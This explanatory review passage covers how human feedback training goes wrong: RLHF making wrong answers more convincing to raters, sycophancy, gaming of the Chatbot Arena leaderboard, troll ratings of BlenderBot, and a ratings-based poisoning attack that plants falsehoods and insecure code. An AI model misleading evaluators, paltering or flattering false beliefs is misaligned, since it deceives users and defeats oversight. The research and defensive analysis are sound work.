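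New raters then judged 250 questions per task without knowing which model had produced each answer. The 35 raters for the reading task were native English speakers hired through Upwork, who could see the passage and had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

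| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of QuALITY arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

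True correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it isolates how persuasive the wrong answers were. With the first reward, raters ended up wrong more often than they would have been by chance.

Raters put in about as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The result also reflects most raters rather than a few gullible ones, since between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained.

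Before training, the reading model's wrong answers were often easy to spot because it argued for one option and ended with the other, or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence was relevant, the argument was consistent and the logical errors were harder to spot. The programming model's wrong programs became more tangled, so raters relied on testing instead of reading the code, and the programs could pass all the raters' tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program for the same problem.

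Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward, not the training algorithm, caused the problem.

### Could the model have been right?

The reading result is weaker than it appears. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the experiment's code that the training software had cut each passage to 482 tokens. When they used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it classified 86% to 88% of cases as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given only the question, the two options and the argument, without the passage. Since the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, training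 could improve little except the persuasiveness of the arguments.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version of the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and asked the policy to reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the incomplete passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

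Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had left out the information deliberately, because human judges also can't check everything. They have a point, since the raters had three minutes and a 5,000-token passage takes roughly 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. But a rater can at least search the passage for a quotation, and it's hard to see why a realistic experiment would hide most of the passage from the model that has to answer. The original paper also described its training as standard and didn't mention that the passages had been shortened.

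The human measurements are still useful evidence. People with the passage in front of them accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. They also did not retrain the programming model. Its fault was milder, since the software cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions, though a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that training makes wrong answers more convincing when neither the policy nor the reward model can identify the right answer, but poor evidence of how often this happens when both models have the material they need. The critics consider the risk plausible, especially for future models, but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

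*Machine Bullshit* (2025) instead measured how often people made poor decisions after talking to an AI assistant. Before RLHF, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true) did about equal harm. After RLHF, paltering became more harmful, weasel words became less misleading, and empty rhetoric showed no significant change. Paltering is hard for raters to catch because they will find nothing false when they check each statement.

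### What preference data reward

Wen and colleagues asked raters only whether the answer was correct. In ordinary preference data, raters choose the better answer overall, so tone, detail and everything else they notice affect the choice along with correctness. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these influences in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*.

The researchers first tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 said it had made a mistake on 98% of questions and GPT-4 on 42%, often when the original answer was correct. The chatbots also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it.

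To find out whether human judgements encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's published data on helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, more authoritative or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the human choice:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

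Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight, estimated with all the other features held fixed. The researchers used Bayesian estimation, assuming beforehand that most weights are small and equally likely to be positive or negative. The model predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The features therefore capture most of what a reward model could learn from these pairs.

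No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, so an answer with one advantage and no other differences would win at most about 56% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest features. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, all else being equal. When a user is mistaken, these two features favor different answers, and smaller differences, such as the quality of the writing, may determine which one wins.

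A confident tone can also sway raters. Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis without some of the data or features, and in some versions an authoritative, assertive manner predicted raters' choices better than agreement with the user did. The summarisation project found that length helps too. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained on a reward learned from Stack Exchange votes wrote longer answers of lower quality.

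This analysis relied on GPT-4 to decide which answer was more truthful and what counted as matching the user's beliefs. An error that fooled both GPT-4 and the rater would therefore not be counted as an error. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticizes sycophancy research more broadly for not examining how people perceive the answers. A rater who chose an agreeable answer may have enjoyed the agreement or may have thought the answer was right.

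Sharma and colleagues tested the conflict between truth and agreement more directly with 266 misconceptions. For each one they prepared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user, a short correction, and a correction with an explanation. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. Both kinds of correction contradicted the user, so the gap between their scores suggests that the short ones scored lower partly because they were unhelpful.

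Human judges also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The judges did not hold the misconceptions themselves, as a user would, and they had no internet access. The researchers made the test deliberately tough by picking each answer that agreed with a misconception as the best of 4,096 attempts, according to a reward model.

### When training amplifies agreement

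A weak KL penalty magnifies even a small six-point advantage, just as it magnified the 60/40 split over a question of taste. If raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 56% of the time, and the reference model gives each answer half the time, the best policy at β = 0.1 agrees 92% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general conditions for this. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. Under the exact solution of the objective, training multiplies the odds of agreement by

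M(agree) / M(correct)

where M is the average of exp(reward / β) over the reference model's answers of that kind. Agreement becomes more common if this ratio is above 1 and less common if it is below 1. In the 56% example the ratio is about 11. A model that agreed 20% of the time would go to 74%, while one that agreed 0.1% of the time would reach only about 1%. A model that almost never goes along with a falsehood gives training little to amplify.

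With light optimisation, only the average reward of each group matters, but with heavy optimisation a few very high-scoring answers can dominate. Suppose every correction scores 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.5 and the tenth scores 1. Agreeing answers score lower on average, so light optimisation (β = 1) makes them less common. Heavier optimisation (β = 0.2) multiplies the odds of agreement over correction by about 15. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would have concluded that the reward was safe.

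The rewards come from raters' choices, but corrections can earn a higher average reward even when raters choose agreement more often. Which kind of answer earns more depends on the average log-odds of agreement winning, taken over pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer. For example, suppose nine corrections in ten are dull and lose to the agreeing answer 60 to 40, while the tenth is excellent and wins 99 to 1. Raters then choose agreement 54% of the time, but the average reward is slightly higher for corrections because the excellent one scores so well. This assumes unlimited data and raters whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula.

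Shapira and colleagues tested real reward models on a set of prompts in which the user was mistaken, generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The correcting answers scored higher on average on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. They then used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets of attempts. As the sets grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

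This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues had found mixed effects in Claude. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. Two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

Newer evidence also suggests that preference training is only part of the cause. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families, taken from different stages of training. The habit of dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every version with later training. When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly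 held answers as often as shaky ones. Later training includes imitating example answers as well as preference training, so the contrast with the earliest versions doesn't show that raters' preferences caused the habit.

### Two faults with different remedies

Raters may reward a wrong answer because they like something about it, or because they can't find the error in the time they have. Wen's raters almost certainly missed the errors, since they earned twice as much for a correct verdict on a reading question as for a wrong one. In Sharma's data, raters seem to have favored agreement because they liked it, though undetected errors may explain some of the effect. A developer could test which explanation applies by telling raters the correct answer and asking them to choose again. Raters who had missed the error should switch, while those who prefer agreement may not.

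If raters like the wrong thing, giving them more time won't help much, and the developer has to change what the reward favours. One way is to change the raters. Shapira and colleagues share the worry that Lambert reports, and conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when people judge answers to their own prompts, but they did not test this. Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler method. They put a request for truthful answers before the conversation when the reward model scored it, and the answers it picked were less sycophantic.

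Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest penalty that keeps agreement at the reference model's level is β × log(M(agree) / M(correct)) whenever that is positive, or about 0.24 in the 56% example. This penalty otherwise changes the trained policy as little as possible. However, the developer has to know which of the user's beliefs are false and reliably detect agreement, which can be as subtle as a choice of emphasis. A policy could also over-optimise against the detector. Shapira and colleagues do not test the penalty in training.

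If raters can't see the error, they need more time, better tools or expert help. Sharma and colleagues also suggest combining the preferences of more people, but that helps only if each rater is right more often than wrong. Before training, Wen's raters accepted 41% of the wrong answers in the first reading setting, and a majority of three independent raters with that error rate would accept about 37%. After training they accepted 65%, and a majority of three would accept about 72%, so voting would make the labels worse.

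AI models can help raters by criticising an answer, writing tests for a program or arguing the opposite side in a debate. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such aids have not tested them on subtle errors that mislead raters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a benefit from debate when the feedback comes from AI models instead of people.

Developers normally catch reward hacking by reading a sample of answers. Wen and colleagues point out that this check may fail here, because the answers that fool raters can also fool developers. In their experiment, a detector that read a model's internal activity was little better than guessing on their programming model, although it had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The researchers found the errors because they had chosen tasks with answers they could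 check independently, and much of what people ask a chatbot has no such answers.

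## Public votes as a target: Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena is the public website whose votes Wen and colleagues used to train a reward model. It opened in 2023 under the research organisation LMSYS and was later taken over by a company called LMArena, now Arena. The site is best known for its leaderboard, which developers often cite when they launch a model.

A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, calling a tie or marking both as bad. The site chooses the pair and reveals the names only after the vote. Votes from people who already know the names don't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Blind voting stops people from favouring a famous brand. But unlike InstructGPT's raters, the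 voters judge answers to their own prompts, follow no guidelines and may not know the right answer.

The site fits the votes to the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that turns preference pairs into rewards, but with one strength for each chatbot instead of one for each answer. Beating a strong opponent therefore raises a rating more than beating a weak one. The ratings use a scale borrowed from chess, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

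P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Excluding ties, a model that leads another by 50 points should win 57% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 100 points should win 64%, so even a model far ahead on the leaderboard loses many comparisons.

### The Llama 4 submission

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025. An entry named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" took second place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Researchers then noticed in Meta's documentation that this was a different model from the released one. The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* reported that Meta called it an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality".

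LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the entry. In them, the entry consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). People who tried the public version found that it lacked this style. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena complained that Meta had not interpreted its rules as LMArena expects developers to, and had not made clear that the entry was tuned to please human voters. Shapiro reported that Meta denied cheating and described the submission as normal experimentation.

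LMArena then tested the released version. Wiggers reported in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all older. This fits reasonably well with Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, which places the released model 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time of its release, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from losing the long answers and emoticons.

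LMArena promised to tighten its policies. Under the version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* dated 30 April 2026, a developer can list a model before its public release only after confirming in writing that the listed version is identical to the one it will release. The developer must also release the model within two weeks of the score. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. LMArena has said that it always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the Maverick entry.

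### Publishing the best of many tests

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that some developers could also climb the leaderboard by choosing which results the public saw. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The team analysed 2 million battles involving 243 models. They found 27 unreleased Meta models and 10 from Google competing under code names between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories. Meta's appeared in March, just before Llama 4. The researchers concluded that only a few developers knew they could test many versions privately and publish just the best score.

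LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denied any preferential treatment. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, that LMArena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, and that its policy on such tests had been public since 1 March 2024. That policy (LMSYS, 2024) did allow developers to test unreleased models anonymously. But LMArena also promised in its reply that a future version would explicitly allow several variants of a model, so the original wording had probably not made this clear.

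Publishing the best of several scores inflates a rating even if every vote is honest. Suppose a developer submits identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,200, and each copy receives 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. A win rate based on 1,000 votes is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points, or 11 rating points. The developer then publishes the highest score, which tends to be above 1,200 by chance.

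| Identical copies tested | Expected rating of the published copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 |
| 10 | 1,217 |
| 27 | 1,222 |
| 50 | 1,225 |

Votes collected after the developer has chosen a model reduce the effect of luck on its score. If the highest-scoring of 27 copies receives another 3,000 votes, its expected advantage falls from 22 points to between five and six.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. With intervals of about ±21 points, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about one time in four. But a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from that noise.

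The two sides mainly disagree about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports its simulation results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in. That estimate is plausible for luck alone, since the calculation with identical copies gives about 14 points for 50 copies with 3,000 votes each.

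In practice, developers test variants that really differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model, both serious candidates for release, and the two scored 1,059 and 1,097. If the true ratings of 27 variants varied around 1,200 with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best-scoring one would have a measured rating of about 1,246, and about 35 of the 46 points above the average would be a real advantage with voters. LMArena sees this as a benefit because the site has helped the developer find its best model.

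Picking a model variant by its public votes is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, with the public in place of the reward model. If voters give too much credit for length or cheerfulness, the developer will tend to pick a variant with more of it. New votes can't correct this, because the new voters like the same things.

### Access to the votes, and training on them

Singh and colleagues also objected to how the site distributed its data. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt the site sends to that model. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI could appear in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for one from the startup Reka.

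LMArena answered that open models made up 40.9% of its battles, and that the critics' figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama. But the paper counted open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones, which made up 8.9%, and the two groups add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies happened to have many of them. This policy explains the imbalance, but it still gives the leading companies more data for their next models.

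The site had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ranking because the questions change over time. For example, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a multilingual model retired early would miss the questions it was best at. LMArena agreed to make retirements clearer and, in its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, promised a public list from 15 June 2025.

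To measure the effect of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o to compare each model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
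|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly. Repeated prompts may explain part of the gain, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. LMArena replied that the experiment did not measure performance on the site, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. That is a fair objection to presenting the 112% relative gain as a result of live votes. The MMLU result shows only that the gain did not extend to multiple-choice questions, which are a narrow test of whether the model became more useful.

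Arena itself has now provided better evidence, though for images instead of text. In October 2026, it reported training image generators on 5 million of its votes and explicit scoring criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live leaderboard for images. Training on past votes can therefore help a model win new ones, although the scoring criteria may have contributed to the gain.

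Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) proposed in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* that the site release all its data. Every developer could then train on it, which would make the contest fairer. But this would not stop developers from optimising for the votes, and might well encourage more of them to do so.

### Separating style from substance

Months before Llama 4, the site's operators already knew that presentation affected the ranking. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), published on 28 August 2024, introduced an adjustment called style control. It adds measures of style to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that a model's rating no longer includes the votes it wins by writing at greater length. For length alone, the formula becomes

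P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) + γz)

where s is a model's strength and z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens count for a lot when the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long, but for very little when they are 500 and 520. The fitting procedure estimates γ, the effect of length, from all the battles together with the models' strengths.

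Suppose γ is 0.5 and one model always writes twice as much as an equally strong rival. Then z is one third, and the wordier model wins 54% of the votes. It would lead by 29 points in the ordinary ranking, and style control would remove that lead.

The real version also includes the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, reports that length mattered most. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes how, in 2025, the operators extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

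Style control can over-correct. A model that explains its reasoning step by step writes longer answers and may also get more of them right, and the formula can't separate the effects of length and correctness on the vote. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say they would need randomised trials to settle it. A developer can also still gain from any stylistic habit that the formula doesn't measure.

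### Do voters choose correct answers?

The site's founders thought its votes were trustworthy. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported that crowd votes agreed well with those of expert raters. But experts can share the crowd's weaknesses. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and AI models to judge deliberately flawed answers, and found that those with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or ungrammatical.

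In July 2026, Arena published a much larger comparison of votes with factual accuracy. Arena took a random sample of battles, extracted the claims that could be checked on the web, and had AI search agents estimate the probability that each was true. The agents checked more than 2 million claims, and about 87% of those in ordinary text conversations were true. Models' ratings from votes correlated positively but only weakly with their accuracy ratings. Most of the top models lost points when Arena gave accuracy more weight.

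This doesn't mean voters prefer falsehoods. They have good reason to mark down a chatbot that refuses to answer, even though it makes no false claims. Arena also relied on AI agents to judge the claims, although it calibrated their estimates against verified examples. The company now offers a leaderboard that gives accuracy a default weight of 25%, but visitors have to switch it on.

*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) found a closer connection between votes and facts. It used software to split the answers from about 7,000 battles between search chatbots into individual facts, then scored each answer on the important facts it contained. These scores correlated significantly with the votes. The two findings are compatible because an answer can contain both everything the voter needed and some false claims. Voters probably find it easier to see whether an answer covers their question than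 to check every statement in it.

### What happens to the votes now

Arena says that more than 10 million people use it each month and that they have cast over 82 million votes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. LMArena (2026) announced in January that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models, so Arena earns money from companies that it also ranks.

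Arena describes its paid product as evaluation and does not advertise votes as training data for sale. But its *Privacy Policy* lets it share user content, including votes, with AI developers for "evaluating, improving, and developing" their products, which is broad enough to cover training. Arena shares conversations with developers who are testing unreleased models to help them improve those models. It also publishes some of its data for researchers, after removing personal information.

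Since July 2026, developers have been able to get a ranking in under an hour, without waiting for people to vote. Arena's *AutoEval Scores* describes a reward model, trained on millions of past votes, that the company uses to generate votes on new models. In a test on models released after its training data ended, its ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. Arena suggests using it to pick the most promising models from a large pool before testing them with human voters.

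A developer could therefore compare far more variants than the 27 that Meta tested in March 2025. The high correlation doesn't show that this would be safe, because developers probably hadn't yet chosen the models in Arena's test by their AutoEval scores. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the proxy and true scores moved together at first and diverged only under stronger optimisation.

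## Hostile users: BlenderBot 3 and attacks through votes

Most of Chatbot Arena's voters are presumably trying to pick the better answer, but a developer that trains a chatbot on public feedback also has to deal with people who want to make it worse or ruder. Meta studied this problem with BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out.

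In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that conversations with paid workers may not reflect what real users want to talk about. They planned to collect conversations from a public website, retrain the model on them in large batches, and release the data to other researchers. They knew that hostile users were a risk, and mentioned Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which had met such users in 2016.

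Users could click thumbs up or thumbs down on any of the chatbot's messages. After a thumbs-down, they saw a menu of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or other. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better, and users could answer in their own words.

Users did not react to most messages. In an early trial, they liked 4% of the messages from the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, and disliked about 3%. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), a launch post updated a few days after the release, reported that a quarter of participants had given feedback and that 0.11% of 260,000 messages, or about 290, had been flagged as inappropriate. The offensive ones among them still caused a controversy over the first weekend. Fortune (2022) quoted Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, as saying that the replies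 were painful to see but that public demos were needed to build robust systems.

BlenderBot 3 had not learned from any of these clicks when it launched. The team had first compared training methods in a companion study with paid workers, *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022). In one method, best-of-n sampling, the chatbot generates several replies and a model trained on good and bad labels picks one. Another, DIRECTOR, adds a classifier to the language model and combines their probabilities for each next token, so the feedback affects the reply as the model writes it. For a 3-billion-parameter chatbot, best-of-n sampling raised the share of good replies from 49.3% to 53.7%, and DIRECTOR raised it to 55.5%.

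Workers could also say which step had gone wrong, such as the search query, and supply a better version. Training on these corrections gave 56.7%, and adding DIRECTOR raised this to 59.1%. A thumbs-down gives the developer much less information than a correction, but few users will write corrections without being paid. Meta AI's launch post describes DIRECTOR as part of BlenderBot 3's approach, though, according to Shuster and colleagues, the released version used only the corrections.

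### What Meta learned from the public

Meta eventually collected more than 353,000 conversations from people who had agreed to share them, and more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used the 227,637 conversations from before mid-November 2022 to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Users had reacted to about 4% of the chatbot's messages, with about as many likes as dislikes.

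The researchers called a conversation adversarial if the website's safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they admit is fairly arbitrary. An average conversation had 23 messages, so two flagged messages were enough. About a quarter of the conversations met this standard. Paid raters judged 45.5% of the users' messages in these conversations to be good, compared with 75.4% in the others. The difference was smaller for the chatbot's messages, with 77.2% judged good in adversarial conversations and 85.5% in the others.

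People who are rude to a chatbot can still rate it honestly. The researchers checked the users' feedback by showing some of the chatbot's messages to three paid raters and comparing the feedback with the majority view.

| User's reaction to the message | Share that paid raters called good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 89.7% |
| None | 82.5% |
| Nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Off topic | 38.4% |

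Raters' approval was only seven points higher for messages with a thumbs-up than for messages with no reaction. Complaints were much more informative, though raters still approved of more than half the messages that users had called nonsensical. Some of those users may have been careless or malicious, but others probably knew better than the raters what they had wanted. The pattern was similar in adversarial conversations, so the researchers think much of the feedback there was genuine.

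They then trained reward models to predict whether a message was good. A model trained on about 94,000 user ratings was 80.7% accurate, and one trained on about 23,000 labels from paid raters was 88.8% accurate. The comparison favours the paid labels somewhat, because paid raters also supplied the correct answers for the test. Combining the paid labels with the users' ratings, excluding those from suspicious users, brought accuracy to 89.2%.

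BlenderBot 3x learned from good messages by imitating them. For bad messages, its training used the Cringe loss, which compares each token of the message with another token that the model rates as likely, and trains the model to give the alternative a higher probability than the bad token. In tests on a smaller model, training directly on the users' clicks barely helped. It worked much better to train a reward model on the clicks and use it to label all the chatbot's messages, including the large majority that no user had rated.

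The full-sized model went through three rounds of this training. After the first, the researchers noticed that the reward model was failing to detect repeated phrases and bad punctuation, so they added simple rules to catch them. They also excluded positive examples from users who had written unsafe messages.

Paid raters called 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor, and the share they found inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. In a smaller trial on the public website, users liked 3.47% of its messages, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%. They complained slightly more often about nonsense and repetition, but there were so few clicks that the difference may be chance. BlenderBot is very weak by current standards, so these percentages matter less today than the finding that a reward model can make sparse and unreliable clicks useful.

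However, general feedback did not make the model safe. In the most hostile conversations, 64.2% of the smaller model's replies were safe before it learned from the reward model's labels, and 59.8% afterwards. When the researchers taught it to change the subject with a stock sentence, it began to do so in harmless conversations too. They had to vary the sentence to suit the topic and also train the model not to use it in harmless conversations. After that, 99.6% of its replies in the hostile conversations were rated safe, with almost no loss of quality. That figure is probably too high, because the classifier that rated the replies had also picked out the unsafe examples for training.

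### Judging users by their whole record

Rudeness is a poor guide to dishonest ratings, so a developer needs to examine the ratings themselves. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, did this with simulated users, because nobody can be sure what a real user intended. Each experiment used 200 training messages, about ten per user, and each user labeled their own messages as safe or unsafe. Half the data came from honest users and half from trolls, who in the main version gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A classifier trained on all the labels was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 4% when every user was honest.

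As a remedy, the researchers split the data into several parts, trained a model on all but one, and used it to predict the labels in the part left out. They repeated this for each part, so every label was predicted by a model that had not trained on it.

They could then remove every label that disagreed with its prediction, which cut the error to 19%. Removing all the labels from users who disagreed too often worked less well, at 23%, because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels. The best method removed the worst users completely and the suspicious labels from everyone else, which cut the error to 12%, not far from the 8% that perfect detection would have achieved. When there were no trolls, the error rose only slightly, from 4% to 5%.

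A user's record helps because one disagreement with the model is weak evidence, since both honest users and the model make mistakes. Suppose 5% of users are trolls, and 15% of an honest user's ratings disagree with the model's, compared with 70% of a troll's. If a user's only rating disagrees, the chance that this user is a troll is about 20%. If seven of a user's ten ratings disagree, the chance is about 99%, assuming that the ratings are independent. The developer can also distrust the other three, which would have looked fine on their own.

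None of the methods helped against trolls who submitted only subtle unsafe messages and labelled all of them safe. The combined method raised the error from 21% to 28%. The researchers suspect that this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of that kind to contradict the trolls' labels.

Filtering by user also helped on BlenderBot's real ratings, but less. It raised the accuracy of the reward model trained only on users' clicks from 80.7% to 82.0%. Real trolls were probably much less common than in the simulation, and many may not have bothered to click. When Meta later trained on heart reactions, it left adversarial reactions in the data.

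### Teaching a model a falsehood through ratings

Someone who mislabels everything is fairly easy to spot. A more careful attacker might use ratings to teach a model one falsehood without changing the rest of its behaviour. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single user with no special access could do this. Such a user can't write the answers that enter the training data, but their prompts influence what the model writes, and their ratings determine which of its answers the training reinforces.

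The researchers simulated the attack on open models with 7 billion parameters. The main experiments used 2,000 rated examples. The attacker supplied 200, and the other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, the dataset of AI judgements, as a stand-in for ordinary users' feedback. They retrained the model with KTO, which needs only good and bad labels, and then questioned it without the attacker's prompts.

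| What the attacker promoted | Chosen in a two-option question | Produced in answer to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the attack, up from 5% | No effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No effect |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

The two-option results are less alarming than they sound. The question already contains the falsehood, and a model that picked at random would choose it half the time, so a rise from 5% to 51% means that the model lost its preference for the true statement without gaining much of one for the false statement. When the researchers asked openly what the animal was, the retrained model gave its old answer again. The falsehoods reached 16% of open answers only when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were malicious.

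The code result is more worrying because it also held for open requests. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model do something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. The insecure code still worked, so a user might not notice the weakness. Scores on a short general knowledge test barely changed in any of these experiments, so a developer relying on such tests would miss the attack.

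Training with DPO appears to produce much weaker effects than training with KTO, although the researchers call them comparable. With DPO, they report 11% for the two-option questions and 5% for open ones. Their wording leaves it unclear whether the 11% is the total or the increase.

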